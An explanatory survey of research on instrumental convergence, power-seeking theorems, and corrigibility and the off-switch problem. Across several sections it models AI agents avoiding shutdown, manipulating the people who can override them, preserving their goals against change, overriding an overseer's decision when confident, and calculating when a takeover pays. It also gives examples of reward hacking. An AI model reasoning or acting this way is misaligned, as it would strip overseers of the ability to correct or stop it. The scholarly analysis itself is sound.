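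In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Two of them give death the highest utility, and four give it to a fruit. This is the $n=2$ case of the opening calculation, but the theorem also covers procedures that don't maximise anything. One such procedure could take a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and choose death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chose death at every setting would not be retargetable.

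The prediction depends on whether actions or outcomes are relabelled. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down avoids death. If the agent's setting is a list of rewards for actions, most relabellings lead to death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If the setting is a list of rewards for later outcomes, most relabellings lead to climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. A company building a cleaning robot wants to be able to direct it towards a clean room, not a particular first movement.

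They also argue that better training methods make agents more retargetable. DQN, an early learning algorithm, could not train an agent to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards could not send the agent anywhere else. Suppose a better algorithm can train an agent to find a sword a few rooms away, but the agent stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards would then send it after the sword. On this view, weak agents may leave their off switches alone only because they can't learn the complicated series of actions needed to resist.

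Turner and Tadepalli describe extending their results to real agents as speculation. The extension requires that a highly trained agent pursue goals of its own and that different reward functions produce different goals. They also cite Turner's 2022 argument that reward changes a neural network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward afterward. If he is right, we can't count the goals agents might have by counting reward functions.

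*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an agent learns a goal in training, and considers all the goals for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

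Now suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. Training did not involve any of the states ahead, so many goals that rank those states differently fit the training equally well. If one of these goals makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly produces another goal that fits. Shutdown gives its reward only once, so under the new goal the agent does better by continuing, provided it gives enough weight to the future. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ times as many fitting goals favour continuing as favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent would avoid shutdown for $n/(n+1)$ of the goals, which is 90 per cent if $n$ is 9.

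The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. Without this assumption, an agent might lose reward at every step and do best to shut down immediately. The proof also assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the goals that fit its training, and that the new situation can't lead to any state the agent visited in training. If the agent had often reached the same shutdown state in training by accepting shutdown, that experience would limit which goals fit, and the proof would no longer apply. The result is therefore strongest when the agent's situation has the least to do with its training.

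### Four ways to compare power

Tarsney wanted results that did not depend on one kind of environment or on rewards that add up over time. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. At each point, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent with more power can bring about a wider range of them.

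He gives the agent a random utility function that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must not change the function's probability, no utility function can be ruled out in advance, and the agent must not be indifferent among all the outcomes. He doesn't assume that the utilities are drawn separately, so his results cover many cases that the opening calculation does not.

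A goal can then be convergent to three degrees. If a random agent is at least as likely to choose an option that serves the goal as one that does not, the goal is weakly convergent. If it is more likely to choose that option, the goal is strictly convergent, and if it chooses it with probability 1, the goal is absolutely convergent. Tarsney tests four ways of comparing the power that two options offer:

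| Comparison | The more powerful option offers | Strongest degree of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other option's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | A set that extends beyond the other option's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Relabelled inclusion | All the other option's lotteries after some swap of outcomes, and at least one more | Weak |
| Relabelled interiority | A set that extends in every direction beyond the other option's lotteries after some swap of outcomes | Strict |

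Survival is an example of inclusion. A destroyed agent can bring about only the lottery that follows from its doing nothing. If it survives, it can still do nothing, so survival removes no lotteries and usually adds others. The agent may gain nothing from surviving if doing nothing was already its preferred plan, which is why inclusion gives strict but not absolute convergence. Free information also removes no lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

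Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, because they can help an agent succeed at whatever it tries. An agent that gains in this way would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get these resources. But Tarsney admits that supposing any resource helps with every aim is an idealisation. Comparisons by inclusion and interiority also rarely apply to real decisions, since most actions rule out something the alternatives would allow.

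Relabelled inclusion lets us compare more options, but it predicts less about what agents will choose. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, which both give C with probability 1/6 but make B more likely than A. One of them is the upper lottery with A and B swapped, so going down offers more power by relabelled inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make a random agent more likely to go down.

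### Why no ranking of power is complete

One might hope for a single measure of power that would settle every choice. Tarsney proves that no such measure can predict what a random agent would do under his conditions. A case with four outcomes shows why. An agent has to choose between two abilities:

- **Elimination:** it can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
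- **Promotion:** it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/6.

Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Elimination rules out the fourth outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1. Promotion leaves the fourth outcome with a probability of 1/6, which gives an expected utility of 5/6, so the agent prefers elimination.

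Now suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three. Elimination gives it a 1/3 chance of the good outcome and promotion gives it 1/2, so it prefers promotion. Ranking the two abilities by power therefore can't predict both choices.

With four outcomes, the agent prefers elimination if its two middle utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest combined, and promotion if they add up to less. If the four utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the two choices are equally likely. If most agents find nearly everything acceptable, nearly all of them choose elimination, and if most are hard to please, nearly all choose promotion. To predict the choice, you therefore need to know something about how the agents got their goals. Turner and colleagues can assign every state a number only because they calculate it for a particular distribution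 of reward functions.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Different goals call for different kinds of power, but this matters less if an agent can have every kind. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option has a higher expected utility than absolute power, whatever the agent's goal. For example, an agent that could choose any of the four outcomes would have an expected utility of 1 whether it was easy or hard to please. The ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

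An agent may still decline to seek absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt always leads to an outcome with utility 0. The agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/2 from promotion, so it does better to try for absolute power if its chance of success is above 1/2. The agent that likes three outcomes already gets 1 from elimination, so it has nothing to gain by trying. If promotion were its only alternative, it would need a chance of success above 5/6 to do better by trying.

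Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value for agents without a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even the most powerful people today are far from absolute power, and pursuing it is risky. He thinks the most important question is how likely a superintelligence would be to seek power if it had a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. Calculating that likelihood requires assumptions about its goals and the risks it would face.

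An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, in which everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each person has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. None of his theorems covers how often power would become a contest between people and machines.

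### The goals that training produces

None of these proofs derives an agent's goal from a realistic training process. Benson-Tilsen and Soares begin with an agent that already has a utility function. Krakovna and Kramar come closest to modelling training, but they assume that training selects at random among the goals compatible with it. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents would be random or close to random. Real agents might have values that make them avoid power or use it well.

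Such an agent might have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, whatever it would gain. Tarsney thinks this possibility would rule out absolute convergence. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals would have no more reason to expect a dislike of power than a liking for it, so power might still be convergent in Tarsney's weaker senses. But developers know something about the goals because they are trying to shape them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad objects more generally that an agent acts on its own values, not on relabelled versions of them.

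A small amount of shaping could matter a lot in the opening calculation, which assumed nine alternatives to shutdown, with utilities evenly spread from 0 to 1. If training ensures only that the utility of shutdown falls somewhere between 0.9 and 1, the chance that shutdown is best rises from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent. But if the agent becomes more capable and has 99 alternatives, the same training gives shutdown only about a 10 per cent chance of being best. To keep the chance at 65 per cent, training would have to place the utility of shutdown in roughly the top hundredth of the range.

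## Why some philosophers doubt the conclusion

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He uses the example to separate three claims:

1. **Usefulness:** some subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.
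2. **Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those subgoals.
3. **Catastrophic pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe requires that AI would pursue subgoals such as resource acquisition to a catastrophic degree, but Thorstad thinks most writers defend only the claim that these subgoals would be useful to it. Nearly everyone pursues money in some way, but far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most don't find world domination appealing.

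In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow similarly argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might fail. He adds that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles with no downside, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will use birthday candles.

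Proponents often answer that a superintelligence could acquire power at much lower cost than a person could. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. His objection is only partly right, because wasted time and failed attempts are costs for nearly any goal, and a more capable agent should waste less time and fail less often. But greater capability need not reduce a cost like Thorstad's, which comes from caring about the people he would harm.

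### How much an agent would have to care about people

Nation-states seek power but don't always destroy their rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a state may give at least modest weight to foreigners' welfare, and are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might similarly not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction.

The best reply is that some concern for people may not be enough to protect them. Persuasion's *AI Alignment Is Impossible* gives the example of a sewage pipeline in Washington, DC, that ruptured after long repair delays, caused partly by concern for an endangered bat. Most readers of the story could not believe that anyone had put bats before a sewer. A far more capable AI might find it just as hard to believe that anyone would put a city before a solar farm it wanted to build there. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to *If Anyone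 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general point that the danger is indifference rather than malice.

A calculation shows how much concern would be enough. Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 on its task and adds a bonus $w$ if people keep control of their future. It scores 0.4 by cooperating. If it takes over, it scores 0.9 but loses the bonus. If it tries and fails, it scores 0 and people keep control. With a chance of success $p$, trying is better when

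$$0.9p + (1-p)w > 0.4 + w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 0.9 - \frac{0.4}{p}.$$

When the chance of a successful takeover, $p$, is 0.5, any bonus above 0.1 is enough to make the agent cooperate. When success is certain, the bonus has to be above 0.5. An agent with a bonus of 0.2 would cooperate until $p$ passed 0.57 and then try to take over, even though its values had not changed. A modest concern for people that restrains a weak agent may therefore not be enough once the agent becomes stronger.

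Thorstad describes two ways in which an agent's values could be bad enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares much too little about people losing power, so $w$ is too small. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of success at it outweighs the loss to people. A goal with no upper limit, such as calculating ever more digits of pi, could have this effect even if $w$ were large. A smaller error, such as being slightly too keen for people to drink green tea, would make an agent misaligned but not dangerous.

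The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs everything against everything else. An agent might instead rule out some actions entirely, as a person may refuse to rob a bank no matter how much money is in the vault. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that even AI systems with alien motivations could be safe if they follow instructions on the inputs that matter. That would be easier than giving an agent a complete set of human values. But one of those inputs is a real opportunity to take over, which developers can't safely create as a test.

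### Whether training would produce such an agent

There are many small examples of training gone wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the red brick's height when the system let go. It learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall. Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it entered a place with plenty of keys, it began collecting them and ignoring the chests.

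Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue and that developers may miss some of them. But he argues that no known example comes close to the error that catastrophic pursuit requires, and points out that many involve very simple systems. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and can explain why someone who wants to open chests shouldn't just hoard keys.

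Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gave every living person tumours because this was the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad tested this scenario on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider the plan. Its answer rejected the plan on moral grounds.

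The exchange is good evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because Thorstad's question described the harm. An agent would have to notice the harm itself and then give up progress on its task to avoid it. The exchange still counts against the older picture of a machine that takes an instruction literally because it can't understand what people meant.

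### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad thinks proponents turned to mathematics partly because informal arguments like these had failed to persuade. He has three objections to the theorems that Turner and colleagues proved.

**The theorems don't show that a machine would try to disempower people.** Turner and colleagues show that many agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad regards this as an answer to people who say they could simply switch off a machine that was trying to disempower them. The theorems define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too. Keeping options open also doesn't clearly require getting rid of people. Gallow points out that an agent could lose options by doing so, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

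In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives a reason to worry that even a benevolent agent might avoid shutdown. People who can override an agent may stop it before it achieves its goal. An agent that wants people to do well would have a reason not to kill them, but it might still gain by manipulating the few who can override it. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize the total welfare of 8 billion people, 1,000 of whom can stop it. Even if controlling those 1,000 people made their lives worthless, the total would fall by only one part in 8 million. The agent would do better to control them if freedom from interference raised the total by more than that.

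This argument connects shutdown avoidance to a loss of human control without assuming a hostile goal. It doesn't establish that extinction would follow, and Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would have a reason not to interfere with them.

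**A trivial change can reverse the result.** Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorem as in the larger-room example, most reward functions then favour Dreamland.

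The simple counting argument changes in the same way. If $m$ dream states replace the single shutdown state, the chance that one of them is better than all $n$ other outcomes is

$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

If there are nine other outcomes, the agent's chance of choosing Dreamland rises from 10 to about 92 per cent when Dreamland has 100 states instead of one. To anyone outside, though, an agent in Dreamland might as well be switched off.

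Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much alike and value them equally, then the number of states is weak evidence of what it will choose, and so is the fact that shutdown is only one state.

A defender of the theorems could treat Dreamland like the corners of the warehouse, and count only the differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals. For a theorem prover, those would include whether the world outside contains a proof, but not which sheep it counts. This answer is reasonable for agents that companies build to do work in the world. But it assumes something about those agents' goals, and the theorems were supposed to need very little information about goals.

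**An agent doesn't act on relabelled goals.** In the two-room example, an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each place in the left-hand room and 1 to each place in the right-hand room will shut down. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the places on the right, the relabelled agent goes right instead. Thorstad calls this fact "motivationally inert", because the actual agent acts on its original rewards. The relabelled version is informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with those rewards.

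Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A man with those values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think he came close to being that man. If the options also include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions make some crime the best option. Adding crimes to the list raises the number of such assignments from 1 to 18 without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

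Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial reply, because it counts only goals that fit an agent's training. But it assumes that all of these goals are equally likely, and Thorstad would reject that assumption for a system that had learned a lot about human morality.

Proponents also don't need to assume that goals are random, because training might favour power-seeking directly. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that reinforcement learning, and the characters that language models learn to play, can make a model tend to seek power whether or not power is useful for its other goals. If so, developers would have to worry about power-seeking even if every argument for instrumental convergence failed. But evidence for such a tendency would have to come from studying trained models rather than from counting relabelled goals.

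### What random desires would lead to

Gallow concedes more to proponents than Thorstad does. He assumes that a superintelligence would have desires and that, without careful design, they would be like a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks what it would be likely to choose if it were perfectly rational.

Gallow's model gives each complete way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. Since we don't know these numbers, he treats them as random. He assumes that they all have the same average, that each is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that learning one gives us no information about the others.

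He also describes outcomes in enough detail to include what the agent chose, so two different options never lead to exactly the same outcome. An agent might therefore care whether it stayed on and found a proof itself or shut down and someone else found it.

If the agent's only choice is between surviving and shutting down, the expected utility of each option is a weighted average of random numbers, all with the same mean. The difference between the two averages is as likely to be positive as negative, so survival is better half the time, however many outcomes could follow it. The same reasoning applies to a single choice between gathering resources and not gathering them, so Gallow gives neither survival nor resources better than even odds.

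**Leaving less to chance.** With three or more options, each is still as likely to beat any other as to lose to it, but they need not all be equally likely to come first. Gallow adds the assumption that every outcome's number comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. An option $A$ that gives each outcome $W$ a probability $P_A(W)$ is then more likely to be best if it has a higher value of

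$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

If the value an agent places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected value of an option that is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes varies half as much as that of an option with a certain outcome, because very good and very bad outcomes tend to cancel out. The uncertain option is therefore less likely to be either the best or the worst. Gallow doesn't think this helps Bostrom, because an agent may find it hard to foresee what it would choose after enhancing its own mind, and the result of an attack on humanity would depend on how people responded.

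Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, changing its desires can't help and may hurt. Gallow lets the agent care about the change itself, so that getting $a$ with its old desires and getting $a$ with its new ones have separate utilities. If all three utilities come from the same distribution, the agent does better to keep its desires two times out of three, because it can then choose the better of two outcomes instead of being limited to one. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

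Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days. Each day it can take the prize and end the game, or wait and keep the later prizes available. If the agent's preferences are random and it loses nothing by waiting, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favorite, so it will usually wait. This resembles the argument that an agent would usually avoid shutdown, with the first prize in place of shutdown.

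But Gallow shows that an agent can keep choices open by risking its life. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to nine rounds. It has ten plans, from stopping at once to playing every round, and nine of them begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the ten would pull the trigger at least once 90 per cent of the time and would have only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the game.

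The roulette example also shows an oddity in the model. The agent's desires for different outcomes are unrelated, so it is as likely to prefer surviving four rounds to stopping at once as the reverse. A theorem prover would have no preference for surviving four rounds over stopping, because playing would not help it find a proof and dying would end the search. Gallow defends his detailed outcomes with the example of an agent that would rather keep calculating pi than take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms. But an agent that cared only about digits would also count the lost time against taking the break.

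This is largely why Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent can choose to do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Gallow treats doing nothing and being destroyed as different outcomes, so an agent might prefer being destroyed. His even odds are correct for agents whose desires are as likely to concern their own choices as anything else, but they are a poor guide to agents that mainly want some result in the world.

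Clark answers Gallow with the older argument that being switched off early interferes with any goal that takes time to achieve. This argument doesn't assume that the agent's desires are random. It is true, but it shows only that staying on is useful to the agent, and Gallow was asking what the agent would do.

### More useful than what?

Some philosophers doubt even the claim about usefulness. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely than some alternative would, so we need to know which alternative. Doing nothing won't always work as the alternative. In one of his examples, a job applicant will get the post if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely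 than doing nothing does.

Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Leaving out the alternative can make a harmless fact sound alarming. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That gives him a reason to eat people rather than poison, but it gives us no reason to avoid him, because he has plenty of other things to eat.

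Sharadin applies the same test to an agent that seeks extreme amounts of resources. For almost any goal, seeking extreme amounts is better than seeking none. But this is dangerous only if the agent can't seek a moderate amount instead, and it nearly always can. He suggests that a basic income for every agent would ensure this, though he means this to show how weak the argument is, not as a policy proposal. It would be more worrying if extreme amounts were better than moderate amounts for almost any goal, but this is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and a person whose goal is to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

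He finds the same problem with another account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the goal describes. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal by counting another grain, but owning more of the world does not in itself bring the agent closer to a full count.

Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, for which more resources could always be useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He adds that even if an agent would benefit from having extreme amounts of resources, it might do worse by pursuing them, since the attempt is harder and could fail more disastrously. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

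Sharadin is right that having more resources rather than none can be useful without being useful for almost any goal. But people don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and commercial demand for persistent agents could make open-ended goals common among real agents even if few possible agents would have them. Sharadin's point about pursuit also depends on how capable the agent is, because a more capable one might face little extra difficulty or risk in seeking extreme amounts of resources. Proponents who make these replies have to give up the claim that almost any goal would be dangerous and argue instead that the goals companies are likely to give capable agents would be.

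### Whether an agent would protect its goals

Gallow thought that keeping its desires was the most plausible thing for a random agent to do. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose a chess robot is about to change its goal from winning at chess to playing checkers. Until the change, it can pursue winning at chess in every way available. After the change, it no longer has that goal, so if it neglects chess, it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. They conclude that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational.

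One reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that future AI systems may well have preferences that cover this case. Let $V_{t_0}$ be the agent's values now, at time $t_0$, and let $s_t$ be the state of the world at a later time $t$. The agent might try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big],$$

the expected total value of all later states, judged by the values it has now. If the chess robot has preferences like this, it will see a future without chess as a loss while it is still deciding whether to change. The reader thought developers would probably build such systems, because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too.

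This reply works for an agent that cares about what happens after its goals change. Omohundro and Bostrom had that kind of agent in mind, and one example is an agent that maximises expected utility over future outcomes. But this concern for the future is an additional feature of an agent's goals, and an agent could be good at choosing means without it. Southan makes a related point about morality. An agent that believes some act is wrong might have a reason not to become an agent that would do it. But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts, so its defenders can't rely on them to show that agents would preserve their goals.

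The dispute matters in practice because developers could correct a mistaken goal with much less resistance if capable agents did not care about keeping their goals. Such agents might still resist being switched off, though, because that could stop them from achieving a goal they still have.

### Whether the idea is too vague to test

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticizes the whole concept of instrumental convergence. Arepo, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong and claims no expertise, had recently spent 200 to 300 hours learning about technical AI safety. The essay treats instrumental convergence as one of the sweeping predictions that people make before they have any evidence, and argues that such predictions have rarely come true. Arepo also thinks that writers have defined the idea so loosely that it may never have predicted anything, and that even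 its best interpretation is a poor guide to how AI systems behave.

Arepo nevertheless finds the idea widely accepted among people who work on AI safety, including in their accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. Arepo recommends replacing it with a framework better supported by evidence, and warns that scenarios based on instrumental convergence could do harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

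The complaint about definitions is partly fair, since Bostrom's definition doesn't separate whether a subgoal is useful from whether an agent will pursue it, and the mathematical papers measure power in different ways. But an idea with several clear versions is ambiguous, which is a smaller fault than incoherence. Tarsney's and Gallow's theorems follow from exact definitions. People can test the claim about pursuit by observing whether AI systems with different tasks resist shutdown or gather resources they weren't told to gather.

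Arepo's point about past predictions is some reason for caution before anyone has looked at the evidence, but it gives little guidance once researchers have observed how real systems behave. Evidence could also count against Omohundro's original claim. For example, the claim would fit badly with a tendency that appeared in some systems and not others when nobody had done anything to counteract it.

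### Whether a modest probability is enough

Gallow argues against Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Even if catastrophe isn't the default, it could still be likely enough to worry about. Carlsmith, for example, wrote a long report on the danger when his estimates implied only about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

One of Gallow's theorems even helps this reply. If an agent with random desires has $n$ options, it has at least a

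$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

chance of choosing any given one. Each option beats any single rival half the time. An option that has beaten one rival probably has a high expected utility, which makes it more likely to beat the rest, so its chance of beating all $n-1$ is at least what we get by multiplying the halves together. With three options, the minimum is 25 per cent. If one of the three were to exterminate humanity, few people would find that reassuring.

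The minimum falls quickly as the number of options increases, from about 0.2 per cent with ten options to less than one in 500 million with 30. The same minimum applies to the harmless options. Gallow compares the agent's biases to people's liking for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Similarly, an agent might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

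Even if each agent is unlikely to try to seize power, the chance that at least one of many will try could be large. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of trying, that chance would be about 86 per cent. Agents that run on copies of the same model would probably not be independent, and an attempt might fail. But with so many agents, it is not enough to show that a typical one would behave well.

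Thorstad replies that governments and donors have taken the danger very seriously, and that this much concern requires a correspondingly strong argument. He is right that a mere possibility would not justify it. But showing that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic pursuit does not show that it is very unlikely. Someone who initially put its probability at 5 per cent might lower that estimate after reading him and still have good reason to fund precautions. Gallow thinks a better estimate will require careful empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

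## Whether an agent can be built to accept being switched off

Omohundro expected AI systems to have a drive to survive only where nothing counteracts it, so someone can accept his argument and still hope to build an agent without that drive. Nate Soares and three colleagues called such agents "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad (2026) lists their four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

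The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that only waited for the button would meet the first two conditions, so the hard part is meeting them in an agent that is also competent.

### Letting people decide

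One approach is to change the agent's goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that wants whatever is best for a certain person but doesn't know exactly what that is. When it considers an action, it can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

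Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the action's value. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, because it learns from her decision which is true. Lightning could also cut the power, but it would be as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so the robot has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to it.

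Real people make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e,$$

which is better than acting at once while $e$ is below 0.4. If the chance that the action is good is $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, waiting is better when $e < 1-p$. A robot that is 90 per cent sure will wait for someone who errs less than 10 per cent of the time. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. As the robot becomes more confident, it has fewer mistakes of its own for her to correct, and hers matter more.

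People would sometimes want an agent not to accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone to preschool. When they model a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics about its beliefs and the person's errors.

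Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then have little idea which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

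### An agent that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Critics call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that had studied everything people write, say and do might eventually learn nothing more from their verdict on its plans. It could still be uncertain, but it would have no reason to wait for people who couldn't resolve that uncertainty.

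Suppose such an agent is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, and the person overseeing it errs 2 per cent of the time. If a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1 and being switched off 0, then waiting for her decision is worth 0.97 on average and acting without it is worth 0.98, so the agent acts. Even if she pressed the switch, the agent would calculate a 67 per cent chance that the action was good and conclude that she had probably made a mistake.

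If the agent's beliefs are accurate, people lose little by this, because its action is good 99 times out of 100. But its designers may have given it a wrong account of how people's choices reveal what they value. It could then become very confident of something false, and further evidence might not correct it, because it would misread that too. This is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty as a permanent safeguard, though it has less force while the agent still has much to learn from the people it works for.

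*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a robot and a person who know different things, and finds that extra information can make the robot defer either more or less.

### Giving shutdown a value

Soares and colleagues kept the agent's ordinary goal and looked for an addition to its utility function that would make it allow shutdown without otherwise changing its behavior. The obvious addition is to assign some utility to shutdown itself. Suppose a theorem prover expects a utility of 0.8 from continuing. If shutdown is worth 0.7, the prover has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 0.9, the prover has a reason to get someone to press it, perhaps by frightening its operators. Setting the value at exactly 0.8 works only until the prover learns something that changes its expectation, since a promising lemma might raise the value of continuing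 to 0.85 and a dead end might lower it to 0.6.

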